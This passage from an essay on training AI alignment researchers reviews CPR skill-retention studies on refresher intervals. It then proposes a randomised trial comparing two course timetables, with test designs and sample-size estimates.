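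The discomfort may not last. Higham and colleagues' students felt more anxious, and felt they had mastered less, after their first session of recalling a week's material than after rereading it. The difference was gone by the second session, and by the third they felt better about recalling. Students' level may also matter. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found that medical students felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures, whereas undergraduates in an earlier study had felt the opposite. Alignment trainees, many of whom have research degrees, may be more like the medical students. A programme shouldn't abandon reviews because of complaints in the second week.

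### How often to hold refreshers

The best randomised evidence on refreshers comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues assigned 167 people to practise every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months for a year. Each session consisted of one to three two-minute attempts on a manikin, with feedback. The final test required at least 90 percent of chest compressions to have the right depth and rate and a full release.

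| Practice every | Met the standard after a year |
|---|---|
| Month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly best, but the trial doesn't show that a month is the best interval, because the monthly group had roughly twelve times as many sessions as the yearly group and had practised much more recently when tested. Refreshers every three months achieved little more than refreshers every six. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, also found no difference between those intervals, with average scores of 96 and 95 percent on a more lenient measure.

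Beginners may need shorter gaps at first. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, gave 475 nursing students four sessions at daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly intervals. Before practising in the fourth session, students who had trained daily scored 90 percent on compressions and those who had trained quarterly scored 81 percent. For giving breaths, the scores were 88 and 68 percent. But the daily group had last practised the day before and the quarterly group three months before, so the result is little evidence of which group would remember more a year later. It does support teaching a new technique over several consecutive days before spacing out the practice, as the return timetable does.

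*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, found no agreement on the best interval between refreshers. It reports that as little as two minutes of practice a month may help, but that frequent sessions can lead to high drop-out and extra cost.

Research trainees probably don't need monthly refreshers, because their mistakes usually do little harm and they can look up the right answer. Their needs depend on the work they do after the course.

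| Time after the course | Starts research immediately | Waits six months for a post |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | One hour on each technique she will need but hasn't used at work | Half a day, with a new problem on every topic |
| 3 months | Nothing | Half a day, including one experiment to design |
| 6 months | One hour on each technique still unused but likely to matter | Two days of relearning in the fortnight before she starts |
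| 12 months | Delayed test | Delayed test |

A trainee who goes straight into research gets most of her practice on the job. If she works on interpretability, she needs no refresher on activation patching but may forget reinforcement learning. If she still has no plans to use reinforcement learning after six months, she might as well skip the refresher and relearn it when she needs it for a project.

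The trainee who waits needs a fuller schedule, because people lose about half their gains in accuracy after six or seven months without practice, at least on physical skills. Four weeks is close to the best gap in the laboratory study with a six-month delay. In the three-month session she can relearn what she has forgotten before she loses too much, and the final two days make use of how quickly people relearn. These dates are educated guesses, because nobody has tested refreshers for research skills. Two half-days also wouldn't do much for research judgement. A small project with a mentor during the wait would be better, if she can get one.

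Getting people to attend refreshers may be harder than choosing the dates. A programme could take a deposit, as TARA does, and return it after the last refresher. ARENA already asks participants to fill in a two-minute feedback form every day, and it could add a question about an earlier week's topic with almost no extra work.

### A trial of the two timetables

The missing study would randomly assign the trainees in each cohort to the block or the return timetable, with the same exercises, teaching assistants and total hours. Assigning whole cohorts instead would be easier, but the trial would then need many more cohorts to separate the effect of the timetable from other differences between cohorts.

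Everyone would take a test before the course, on the last day, and 6 and 12 months later. Each test would have three parts:

- Unaided tasks, such as writing a short training loop, finding errors in someone else's code and choosing a statistical test.
- A larger task with an AI agent, using the same model for everyone.
- A new experiment to design, without AI, on a question that never came up in the course.

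For the transfer test, a trainee might have two hours to plan a study of whether a model behaves differently when cues suggest that nobody is watching. Her plan would include the controls and the results that would change her mind. At least two researchers would grade each plan without knowing who wrote it, which timetable she had followed or when she took the test.

The final-day scores would favour the return timetable, because its trainees would have reviewed every topic that week, while the others would have last practised neural networks four weeks earlier. A difference of four weeks hardly matters after a year. Taking a follow-up test also gives trainees practice, as it did at Brock, so the unaided tasks at 6 and 12 months should cover different techniques. If the AI model changes between tests, scores on the AI task can be compared between groups but not over time.

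The researchers should name one main result in advance, such as the unaided score after 12 months, and test everyone they can reach, including people who never found research work. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. This gives 63 per group for $d$ = 0.5 and 175 for $d$ = 0.3. A small correction, needed because the standard deviation is itself an estimate, adds one person to each group.

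| True difference (*d*) | People tested after 12 months | Cohorts of 30, no drop-out | Cohorts, 20% drop out | Cohorts, half drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 352 | 12 | 15 | 24 |

A programme can realistically keep drop-out to 20 percent only with effort. About 17 percent of the nursing students in Oermann and colleagues' study didn't finish their four sessions, and more than half of MATS's alumni didn't answer its 2024 survey.

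The larger trial is preferable because better timing gave students an advantage of only 0.24 in real mathematics courses. A trial with 128 people would have about a 40 percent chance of detecting even a true difference of 0.3.

The experiment-design task would require even more people because its grades are noisy. If 30 percent of the variation in grades came from disagreement between graders and other noise, a true difference of 0.3 would look like 0.25, and the trial would need about 500 people instead of 352. Using more graders, or asking each trainee for two designs, would reduce the noise.

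At three courses a year, 15 cohorts would take five years, plus another year for the last follow-up. Much of the syllabus would be out of date by then. The trial would be shorter if several programmes shared it, or if the analysis adjusted for scores on a test before the course. If those scores had a correlation of 0.6 with scores a year later, the trial would need 64 percent as many people, or ten cohorts, allowing for 20 percent drop-out.

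An alignment programme could also test refreshers on the same trainees. In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues randomly assigned nursing students twice, first to shorter or longer gaps between their first four sessions and then to different refresher schedules for a year. At the end of the course, the programme could likewise randomly assign half of each timetable group to receive refreshers.

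A faster way to start would be to compare techniques within the same person, much as Hopkins and Lindsey did in their courses. Each trainee would review a randomly chosen half of the techniques in later weeks and, for the other half, do the extra exercises in the week she learned them. If trainees' scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.6, about 72 trainees would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3, so three cohorts would be enough even with 20 percent drop-out. This version could show within about two years whether reviews help trainees retain the techniques. It couldn't show whether the return timetable makes people better at designing experiments or hurts their projects, because every trainee would have both kinds of practice.
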